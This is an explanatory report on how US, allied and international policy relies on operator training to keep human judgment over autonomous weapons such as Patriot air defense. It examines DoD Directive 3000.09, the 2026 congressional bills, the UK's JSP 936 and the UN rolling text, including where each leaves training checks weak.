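# Operator training as a safeguard in military policy on autonomous weapons

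## Why military policy relies on trained operators

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. US Army air defense crews have had a weapon with such a mode since 1984. US policy allows these weapons but requires safeguards, including training. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires the armed services to provide training alongside testing and doctrine. Training is meant to teach operators the weapon well enough that they will catch its mistakes.

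An operator may have only seconds to catch an automated weapon's mistake. When Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, is in automatic mode and classifies a new track (a moving object on the radar) as a ballistic missile, it launches an interceptor unless the operator stops it. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, puts the time for stopping it at about 15 seconds as of the 2003 Iraq war. In that time the operator has to notice the track, recall that a friendly jet is due back on roughly that heading or that a neighboring battery's radar has been causing false tracks, and decide whether to halt the launch. If the operator halts it and the missile is real, the missile may land on the people the operator is there to protect, but if the launch goes ahead and the track is false, the interceptor may hit a friendly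 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues think 15 seconds is too short to sort out a false track or to settle by other means whether an aircraft is friend or foe.

### Consent and veto

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces how air defense moved from manual to supervisory control. Under manual control, gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear, operated the weapon themselves and fired at whatever threatened them. This became impractical with missiles, because they cost too much to fire in a barrage, targets approach too fast for manual control, and someone has to work out which battery should fire one or two missiles at which target. Computers took over much of that work, and operators moved to supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and intervening when needed. The operator directs a computer,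 which directs the weapon. Under full autonomy, the computer carries out the whole task regardless of the operator.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the range between fully manual and fully automatic control into ten levels, and two neighboring levels matter most for weapons. At level 5, the computer acts only if the operator approves. At level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Cummings and colleagues call these management by consent and management by exception, and Patriot has a mode for each. Policy makes much the same distinction between semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets an operator has selected, though it may find, rank or track them itself. An operator-supervised autonomous system selects its own targets, and its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable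 damage occurs.

Consent and veto systems differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a consent system fires no missile and a real attack gets through, while a veto system lets every launch go ahead, including any against friendly aircraft. Consent therefore seems safer when friendly aircraft are nearby, but only if the operator doesn't simply approve whatever appears on the screen. For this reason, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define "positive human control" as requiring that decisions to shoot or hold fire come from conscious problem solving, not uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendations. Looking back on 35 years of experience with Patriot, Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de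 facto fully automated system". If he is right, a weapon's real place on the ten-level scale depends partly on who operates it, so a policy meant to ensure human judgment has to include training.

### How operators go wrong

People are bad at monitoring automated systems for errors. Hawley and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which armies automate a task because they think the machine does it better than a person, then keep a human operator there to notice when the machine is wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have names for the ways operators fail at this.

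Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, and Cummings and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the screen labels a returning friendly jet as a missile and the operator lets the launch proceed. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came, as when a drone flies in low, no alarm sounds, and the operator never looks at the second display, where the drone was visible. People learn to stop checking a machine that has long worked well, and experimental results that Hawley and colleagues cite in their 2005 report indicate that the more reliable the automation, the greater the damage when it fails.

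The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For example, after a week of false alarms, an operator might halt an engagement against a real missile. In a related case that worries Hawley, operators facing a mass missile attack supervise the system so closely that it cannot keep up.

An operator is more likely to make either error without situation awareness, which is an accurate understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator with situation awareness sees a track, recognizes it as a friendly aircraft returning home and expects it to turn toward the airfield within a minute. Supervisory control tends to reduce this awareness, because a person who is not actively doing the task loses track of the situation and takes longer to catch up when something goes wrong.

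Operators also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Late in a quiet watch, a sailor might miss a faint radar contact that he would have caught in the first ten minutes. Research that Hawley and colleagues summarize finds that even highly motivated people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour when little is happening on the display. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down readings without thinking about them. In an email quoted by Hawley, Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

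### From training to a good decision

For training to protect against all this, five things have to hold, each resting on the ones before it.

1. Training gives the operator knowledge of the system: what it does, how often it errs and under what conditions.
2. Knowledge gives well-calibrated trust, so that the operator relies on the system where it is reliable and doubts it where it is not.
3. Trust and skill together give sound judgment about the engagement on the screen.
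4. That judgment survives combat, with its fear, its fatigue and its operational tempo (the pace and duration of operations a unit must sustain).
5. The operator has the time and the authority to act on it.

A chain like this can be weak even when every link looks strong. If each link held nine times in ten (an invented figure), independently of the others, all five would hold only about six times in ten.

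Trainers have the most control over operators' knowledge, but even there they depend on engineers. Hawley and colleagues want operators to learn the system's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its errors, and the circumstances that bring those errors out. Trainers can teach this only if the developers have tested the weapon to the limits of its performance and reported the results honestly. They cannot program a simulator to reproduce a fault that nobody has discovered. Machine learning adds a further limit. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that with systems built from large datasets, even the developers may be unable to trace how an input led to an output.

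Calibrated trust is harder to teach than knowledge. Operators need what researchers call situation-specific trust, which means learning to recognize the contexts in which the system's recommendations are suspect and relying on them otherwise. Teaching general suspicion doesn't achieve this, because a crew that doubts everything has replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. Hawley and colleagues concede that even well-prepared operators may not achieve situation-specific trust. The system's design also matters, since operators can hardly judge when to doubt a label if the display gives no indication of what it is based on.

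Operators need practice to judge live engagements well, and staffing decisions determine whether they stay in the job long enough to get it. Hawley complains that routine Army personnel practices move Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they become truly proficient. Workload also affects performance. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues report, operators who supervised 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles performed significantly worse, and had poorer situation awareness, than operators who supervised 8 or 12. The drop appeared at low tempo as well as high. Instructors can prepare operators for a heavy load but do not decide how heavy it will be. Similarly, a unit can rehearse combat under stress, but commanders and manning levels determine how long the watches last and how much anyone sleeps.

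Training has almost no effect on how long operators have to veto a launch or who has the authority to stop one. Designers and the speed of the threat determine the time available, and orders determine the authority. Training can still help at the margin. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that highly skilled people rebuild situation awareness after an interruption faster and with less apparent effort than novices do. In a 15-second window, that could determine whether an operator intervenes in time, but it doesn't help if the window is too short for anyone. Hawley considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for the job.

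### Three things called training

Part of the difficulty is the word, which people use for three quite different undertakings.

Instruction on a system teaches the operator what the weapon does and which controls to use. An army can schedule, test and certify this instruction. It is also well suited to drills, which Hawley and colleagues consider appropriate for setting up a launcher but not for fighting an air battle. They warn that a trainee can pass every task on the checklist and still not know how to do the job as a whole.

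Developing expertise means working repeatedly through realistic problems with a coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of this practice, or about two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. When Hawley and colleagues wrote, a US Patriot officer could qualify for the console in about eight months and an enlisted operator in about nine. Training took more than three times as long for Israeli Patriot officers, who needed at least 31 months, and for American en route air traffic controllers, who needed 28 to 40. The hours are a rule of thumb, and the comparison does not establish how long the US course should be.

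Training hours alone are not enough, because what operators practice also matters. Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, which is useful when the system works as it should, from adaptive expertise, which is useful when it does not. Policy needs adaptive expertise, because an operator who can handle only expected cases adds little to a machine that already handles them.

Wood and Rebera make the fullest recent case for training that develops operators' practical judgment and aims to shape their character as much as their skill. Following Aristotle, they hold that a person of good judgment sees what a situation calls for without working it out from a rule, and that people acquire this capacity through habit and experience. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss everything that bears on whether anyone should attack him. Since nobody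 can fully inspect an opaque system, Wood and Rebera want operators to get to know it much as a handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes a related case for modeling human-AI teams on human-animal teams, arguing that explanations and transparency will not be enough for trust. It also concedes that comparing a system to familiar animals such as dogs could lead people to trust the system too much.

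Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue, overload and distress use up. They argue that a commander should hand a task to an opaque system only when she would otherwise have too little judgment left for later decisions, and that superiors should take this choice away from subordinates who cannot make it well. They present this as one layer of protection among several, complementing technical and institutional measures.

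Their argument is philosophical, and they report no trial in which this kind of formation improved anyone's decisions. The formation also relies on a tired commander to judge how tired she is, when fatigue has already impaired her judgment. It seems most useful for choices made ahead of time, such as whether to put a battery in automatic mode tonight and with what limits, and is much less useful to an operator who has 15 seconds to stop a launch.

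## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires of training

An operator with 15 seconds to stop a launch has to rely on prior training. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains the rules on what US forces must teach. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, approved the current text, which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced one from 2012. The directive is an internal order that binds the services that buy weapons and the commanders who use them. Because it isn't a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

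The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Some of its training requirements cover all of these systems, while others cover only those that senior officials must review before a service may field them. An air defense battery like Patriot doesn't need that review.

### The duties, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1.2.a sets out the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and the means of meeting it. The services test the hardware and software, and they establish training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (standard ways of doing a job). These measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures will be rare and limited. They must also provide confidence that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area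 its commander and operator intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. Training is therefore part of the case that a weapon is safe to field. Unlike a test of how often a radar mislabels aircraft, however, a course provides no evidence about its graduates until someone measures what they can do.

The same paragraph sets the standard for displays and controls. They must be "readily understandable to trained operators", make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, and give feedback on the system's status. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A designer can meet this standard with a screen that would confuse a novice, because operators are expected to have learned to read it in training. The screen meets the standard even if that training was poor.

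Paragraph 2.4 makes the under secretary for personnel and readiness responsible for policy on training individuals, units and staffs to use these weapons. The most direct duty, in paragraph 2.9.b(7), requires the heads of the services, of Special Operations Command and of the defense agencies to certify that their operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures) so that they can exercise appropriate levels of judgment. The training must also equip operators to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a unit may fire. Under paragraph 2.9.b(8), the same leaders must set up training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including after an enemy has interfered with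 it.

Paragraph 2.12.a requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as space, to use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing, its certification and its operators' training. If a battery's crews had practiced only in the mode where the computer waits for their consent, a commander who ordered them to use automatic mode would seem to breach this paragraph, even if the weapon was capable of operating in that mode.

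Paragraph 4.1.d applies only to weapons that need senior review. Before a service fields one, the department's under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that it meets several conditions. Item (1) requires a demonstration that the training, interfaces and doctrine allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. Item (4) requires that adequate training be available, periodically reviewed and in use.

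The directive requires services to certify operators for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, but it requires a demonstration that the training works only for weapons under senior review. The demonstration is the stronger check because it requires evidence of what trained people do with the weapon. As the directive is worded, a service can certify operators once they have completed the right course, whether or not anyone has seen them catch an error.

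Paragraph 4.2 lets the deputy secretary waive the whole senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't extend to paragraph 2.9, so a service that rushes a weapon into a war must still certify the people who operate it, which makes certification the only check on operators that applies in every case.

### Changes from the 2012 text

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012. The 2023 version keeps the duty to certify operators almost word for word, and most of the changes that affect this duty are in the surrounding provisions.

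| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon works as intended | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Human judgment in the design | The design must allow it "in the use of force" | The design must allow it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes" |
| Supervised defenses that skip senior review | Local defense of crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Adds defense by weapons located away from the base or platform, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
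| Who can request a waiver | Three senior officials together | Any one of four |
| What the waiver can cover | Everything in the senior review except the legal review | The whole senior review, though services must still conduct legal reviews under another paragraph |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | Not among the listed exclusions | Excluded |

Replacing "will ensure" with "sufficient confidence" weakened the requirement but made it more realistic, since no amount of testing and training can ensure that a weapon behaves as intended in a war. The 2023 text also added the department's ethical principles for AI, under which relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The directive has no measure of either sufficient confidence or appropriate understanding.

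The wider exemption matters more for training. In 2012, a weapon was exempt from senior review if it defended the crewed base, ship or vehicle it was on. Since 2023, the weapon can be elsewhere on a network, and it can be defending an uncrewed boat. More weapons are now fielded without a senior official checking the operator training, and the certificate that has to make up for this is no stricter than before.

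### What the certificate leaves open

Suppose an Army lieutenant completes the course for a Patriot-type battery, receives her certificate, and then spends 14 months in a supply job. The Army then sends her overseas to work 12-hour nights at the console, using a software version released while she was away. Nothing in the directive would require her to requalify first, though Army regulations may well do so.

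The directive sets no minimum hours of training and no pass standard, such as a share of false tracks that an operator must catch in a simulator. It also sets no expiry date for an operator's certificate. It doesn't require anyone to test operators when they are tired or have only seconds to decide, although they will work in those conditions. Nor does a service have to publish pass rates or exercise results, so nobody outside it can tell how good its crews are.

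The directive sets stricter rules for the weapon than for operator training. After a weapon's first round of operational testing, changes to its software must go through new checks so that an update doesn't degrade a critical safety feature. The directive doesn't require operators to retrain when the software changes, and provides only for a periodic review of courses. It also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to maintain certification processes and curricula for the people who test the weapons, but the closest provision for operators is the general power over training policy in paragraph 2.4.

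Some of these omissions are easy to defend. The directive applies to missile batteries, ships' guns and homing munitions, and a single figure for training hours would be absurd for most of them. Such details normally belong in service regulations, and an enemy might learn from a published pass rate which units are weak. But the department could leave the numbers to the services and still require each service to set a standard, test operators against it under realistic strain, and report the results to someone outside its own chain of command. The directive requires none of this, so a service that has bought a weapon and needs crews for it decides for itself whether those crews are ready.

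The directive's definitions would support a stricter rule. They include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, and the services must minimize failures. But minimizing means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive doesn't define an acceptable level.

### Two weapons through the flow chart

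The directive includes a flow chart that shows which weapons need senior review. For example, the Army might propose a new air defense battery much like Patriot and a new munition that flies to an area, looks for enemy armored vehicles and attacks the ones it finds.

A weapon needs no review if senior officials have already approved something substantially the same, or if the Army means to use it only semi-autonomously. Neither new weapon is exempt. The battery has an automatic mode in which it selects its own targets. The munition isn't semi-autonomous, because its operator chooses only an area and a type of vehicle. Under the directive's definitions, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a particular model of tank doesn't count as one. A homing missile launched at one column of vehicles that the operator had picked out would be semi-autonomous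 and would need no review.

The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend a base or a crewed platform against a time-critical or saturation attack. A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than the defenders can deal with one at a time. The battery qualifies because an operator can stop its launches and it protects a base full of people against missiles that arrive within minutes. Its targets are missiles and aircraft, and an aircraft is presumably materiel even with a pilot inside. The battery therefore goes through ordinary acquisition rules, and no senior official has to verify its training.

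The munition doesn't qualify, because it attacks instead of defending. It also falls outside the exemptions for defending uncrewed vehicles and for using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. So it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the training for it demonstrably allows appropriate levels of judgment.

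Training therefore gets the closest scrutiny for the weapon whose operator may have had hours to plan the launch. The main check on the battery's operator, who may have only 15 seconds, is the Army's own certificate.

The reasons for exempting the battery are that automatic fire is hardest to do without when an attack leaves no time to spare, the targets are machines, and a person is watching. The battery must still pass the directive's hardware and software tests, and its program must document why it is exempt. Commanders cannot use it outside the exempt role without getting approval first.

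But the exemption is justified only if operators can actually supervise the weapon. If Hawley is right that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, a weapon with such a crew lacks the supervision that justified skipping the review. It may still count as operator-supervised, because the directive's definition concerns only the weapon's design, which includes a veto button. For these weapons, the directive doesn't require anyone outside the service to check whether the crew is trained well enough to use that button in time.

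### Software that is not a weapon

Since 2023 the directive has also excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". This exclusion matters for decision-support systems, the software that recommends or ranks options for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces already use such software to choose targets at high speed.

Suppose a program in a command post analyzes drone video and produces a ranked list of buildings to strike. An analyst approves one, and an aircraft bombs it. The program doesn't fire anything, so it probably isn't a weapon system, although the directive relies on the department's dictionary to define that term. If the directive doesn't cover the program, it doesn't require any service to certify that the analyst knows how often the program is wrong.

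The directive's training requirement covers the same function only when it is built into a weapon. If a battery's own computer ranks the tracks on the screen, the service must train and certify the operator who reads the ranking. An analyst who reads a similar ranking on a laptop may need no certificate, even though the analyst can be just as prone to automation bias and the mistake can kill just as many people. Other rules on targeting and on military AI still apply to the analyst.

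### Appropriate levels of judgment when there is no time

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, as Xiaodon Liang pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This flexibility can be useful, because using a gun to shoot down missiles aimed at a ship calls for a different kind of human involvement than striking a truck.

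A flexible standard can end up requiring nothing. How much judgment is appropriate presumably depends partly on how much time operators have, and they have less as missiles get faster and drones arrive in larger numbers. If 15 seconds of judgment is appropriate when operators have only 15 seconds, then by the same reasoning they need not exercise any when they have no time at all. Human judgment could disappear this way without anyone breaking the rule, so the rule doesn't protect anyone.

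The usual answer is that people can exercise their judgment before a launch. A commander exercises judgment over every later launch by deciding where to put the battery, which mode to use, which sector to cover and which corridors to keep clear for friendly aircraft. The 2023 text supports this reading. It requires officials who review a weapon before development to verify that its design allows appropriate judgment in the "planning and employment processes", a phrase that the 2012 text didn't have.

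Early judgment can deal with the risks that planners foresee. If a friendly jet is due to return along a planned route, the commander knows it is coming and can keep the battery out of automatic mode for those ten minutes. But if a neighboring battery's radar causes false missile tracks, planners can't allow for the fault until somebody has found it. The first time it happens, only the operator at the console is in a position to notice that something looks odd. Supervisors are there largely to catch unforeseen problems like this one.

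There also need to be limits on which earlier judgments count. If any earlier decision counted, the decision to buy the weapon would be enough, and the standard would again be meaningless. A reasonable minimum might be that the commander knows roughly how often the system errs and in what conditions, limits where and for how long it is used, and reconsiders its use when conditions change. The directive includes part of this minimum, requiring commanders to understand a system's limitations and the weapon to stay within the time and area they intended.

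However, if a weapon acts too fast for its operator to exercise judgment, and the standard is met by the commander's decision to use automatic mode, then the commander needs training for that decision. The directive checks commanders less closely than their crews. It requires the services to certify only operators, and it defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Commanders must act with appropriate care, and the services must maintain training that helps commanders understand the weapon, but no one has to certify that the officer who chose automatic mode completed that training.

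### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The directive appears not to have been revised since 2023. Lawmakers and analysts still treated the 2023 text as current in the summer of 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

Meanwhile, in June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026). In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to speed up approval for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026). Many of these weapons could fit the exemption for supervised defenses. If they arrive faster, the services will have less time to work out what their operators need to learn.

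The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write the safeguards into law. Its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, finished on June 10, 2026, included a new framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang found that the framework largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier.

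The Coons-Reed bill would turn much of the directive's review into law, including the requirement to show that training allows appropriate levels of judgment. Each weapon's approval would be valid for only three years, but that limit would not apply to the operator's certificate. The bill would also make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office checks weapons in realistic conditions, responsible for ensuring that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it. This would give someone outside the services a say in whether training is good enough.

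Like the directive, the U.S. Senate's Coons-Reed bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, but its exemption is broader. The directive exempts these weapons from the senior review but still requires their operators to be certified. The bill would exempt them from its policy, reviews and training checks, so only the directive would still apply to them. The committee's text largely follows the bill, so it probably has the same gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), proposed in July, also appears to make an exception for intercepting missiles.

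The senators' bill does little to define "appropriate levels" of human judgment. It sets Level 1 for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail and Level 2 for those that pose a moderate to high risk, but it doesn't specify what a person must do at either level. The bill would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, which would be hard because vigilance fades quickly on a quiet watch. However, the defense secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

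According to Liang, the committee's draft would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an engagement and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban the use of lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026), though that phrase is undefined. The most useful provision for trainers may be a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, since instructors can't teach operators to spot a fault that another unit found but never reported.

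Senator Mark Kelly also added the concept of "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force to the draft defense bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines this as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise informed human agency, partly by understanding the weapon's operational context through training. Training is therefore part of the definition of responsibility for commanders as well as operators, but the definition includes no test of whether the training worked.

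The House bill was less demanding. It called for an update of policy on AI and autonomous systems, according to *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The advocacy group ARI complained that the House draft did nothing to strengthen requirements for human oversight, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

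The House passed its bill on July 22, 216 to 212, but a Senate vote to bring the committee's version to the floor failed, 50 to 46. By mid-September, the two chambers were about to start negotiating a common text, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The bill was still in dispute on November 12, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons were still a proposal at that point.

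The test office may not be able to take on the new work. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office already evaluates the weapons it oversees in realistic conditions, and these evaluations are the most likely way to discover weak training before a war.

A change in personnel rules could help operators more than any of these texts. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics. A career field that kept people at the controls for years would answer Hawley's complaint that the Army moves Patriot operators on before they become truly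 proficient. The command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and the department needs authority from Congress to set it up in full.

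## Training rules in allied doctrine and international texts

America's allies also rely on training to keep people in control of autonomous weapons, as do the diplomats who have discussed a treaty on them for more than a decade. Some of their texts cover topics the US directive omits, such as trust and automation bias, or extend training to people who don't operate the weapons. The rules are mostly weaker on checking whether the training worked.

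### The UK's rules on dependable AI

The most detailed allied text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It is an internal directive that uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. It applies to everyone in British defence who develops or uses AI, including civilians. It extends well beyond weapons to systems such as software that recognizes objects in surveillance video and decision-support tools that suggest courses of action. The British rules would therefore cover the strike analyst whom the US directive may leave uncertified.

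British policy calls for "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The appropriate amount and kind of involvement depend on the system and its use, and people can be involved at any stage from design to launch. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British government defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, discusses this idea. JSP 936 sets no minimum, but each project must state where people are involved and who is responsible in every agreed context of use, and must review this when the context changes. It must also analyze how people and machine divide the work in each mode. A Patriot-type battery would therefore need one analysis for the mode that waits for the operator's consent and another for the automatic mode. This is an advance on "appropriate levels of human judgment" because projects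 must put their answer in writing, though a project could still write that all the judgment happens before launch.

The passage on training closely resembles the work of Hawley and colleagues. Users need to understand how a system behaves and where it fails, so they can judge how far to trust it under different conditions. "Users" includes the people who decide whether to employ the system, so an officer who puts a battery into automatic mode needs training as much as the crew does. The training has to include unusual cases that strain both the people and the machine and force a return to an older way of working. For example, a battery's crew might practice for a raid in which a neighboring radar starts producing false tracks and they have to leave automatic mode halfway through. Such exercises build the adaptive expertise that operators need when a system does not work as expected.

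JSP 936 calls such training "critical" and "essential", but it uses "must" only for a general duty to train and supervise staff until they are competent enough. When the ministry published the directive, it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role, so what counts as competent was still undecided. Leaders are responsible for keeping staff competent, which implies some repeat training, but the directive sets no interval for it. After a software update, the project must retest the system with users involved, but operators who took no part in the testing are not required to retrain. The directive also doesn't mention fatigue or workload.

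JSP 936 suggests that crews and AI might train together and learn from each other's behavior. If they do, each team's behavior must be assured case by case. An operator's certificate would then be hard to transfer from one battery to another, because the second battery's software would have learned from a different crew.

The British rules on checking go further than the American certificate. Each of the ministry's major organizations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and all had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The organizations' boards must send the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. The riskiest projects need that official's approval or, in exceptional cases, a minister's. Large or risky projects should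 also have some independent ethics assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) show officials asking the panel for feedback on putting the directive into practice, and include a reminder that training has to be in the budget.

People outside a project examine its evidence, though most of them work for the same ministry. The yearly statement covers AI ethics as a whole, so a board could presumably complete one without reporting how many false tracks its crews caught. The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development. It expects an organization that can't yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

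### Australia's layers and NATO's principles

In 2019, Australia gave the UN expert group on autonomous weapons an informal paper describing a "system of control" that an armed force builds in layers over a weapon's life. Training is one of those layers. The system's appeal is that one layer can make up for a failure in another. For example, if an operator fails to spot a false track, an order keeping an air-defence battery out of automatic mode near a flight corridor may still prevent it from shooting down a jet.

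Having several safeguards helps less when they share a weakness. Operator training, the commander's plan and the safety rules may all depend on the same test results, so all three can fail to guard against a fault that the testers missed.

Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) examines the Australian approach as a way to put broad principles into practice. It argues that the principles generally lack a structure in which they apply, with a legal standard for measuring performance. Agreeing that training belongs in the system, for example, doesn't set a pass standard. At the time of the symposium, Australia had not published its own principles for responsible military AI.

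In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. None is a training rule, but they imply training, since an explainable system is of little use to an operator who can't follow the explanation. Each ally decides what to teach. The UK Ministry of Defence considers its own principles closely aligned with NATO's. It also supports the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which in 2024 was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. That standard would help prevent crews from going untrained only if it covered people as well as software.

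Allies have good reason to care about each other's operator training, because a pilot from one country may have to fly home past another country's missile battery. JSP 936 requires British organizations to satisfy themselves that foreign-made AI meets British policy before they use it. They have no similar duty to check the training of an allied crew whose missiles could hit British aircraft.

### The Political Declaration and the UN text

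The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it, though it isn't legally binding. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits, so that they make judgments suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. The United States has therefore recommended broader training to other governments than its own directive requires the military services to certify, because that certification covers only weapon operators.

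The declaration assumes that training can reduce automation bias, though this is a question for experiments. The UN expert group was more cautious about the effect of training.

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members act by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In its 2023 report, the group called for adequate training of operators and limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, led work on a "rolling text", a draft he revised between sessions.

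The December 18 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommends "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and for those in the responsible chain of command. A second provision recommends training personnel to understand the weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". This would prepare a crew for expected faults but not for unforeseen ones. A separate paragraph recommends that states take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible, but it doesn't prescribe training. A state could instead redesign the display or have a second person check each target, and either might do more good than further training on the risk of trusting the computer too much.

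All of these provisions use "should", but the December text also prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. That prohibition could indirectly make training matter legally, because a commander who doesn't know how the weapon behaves in fog, for example, can hardly anticipate its effects there.

Training is also absent from the text's main list of measures for ensuring human judgment and control, though the list isn't exhaustive. It includes a responsible chain of command, a timely way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Training comes later, under the weapon's life cycle and accountability. In that arrangement, training helps people use controls that are mostly restrictions on the weapon.

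The December text says states should review major modifications for compliance with the law of war but, like the US directive, it does not call for retraining the crew after software updates. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation in January 2026 wanted updates to trigger new training.

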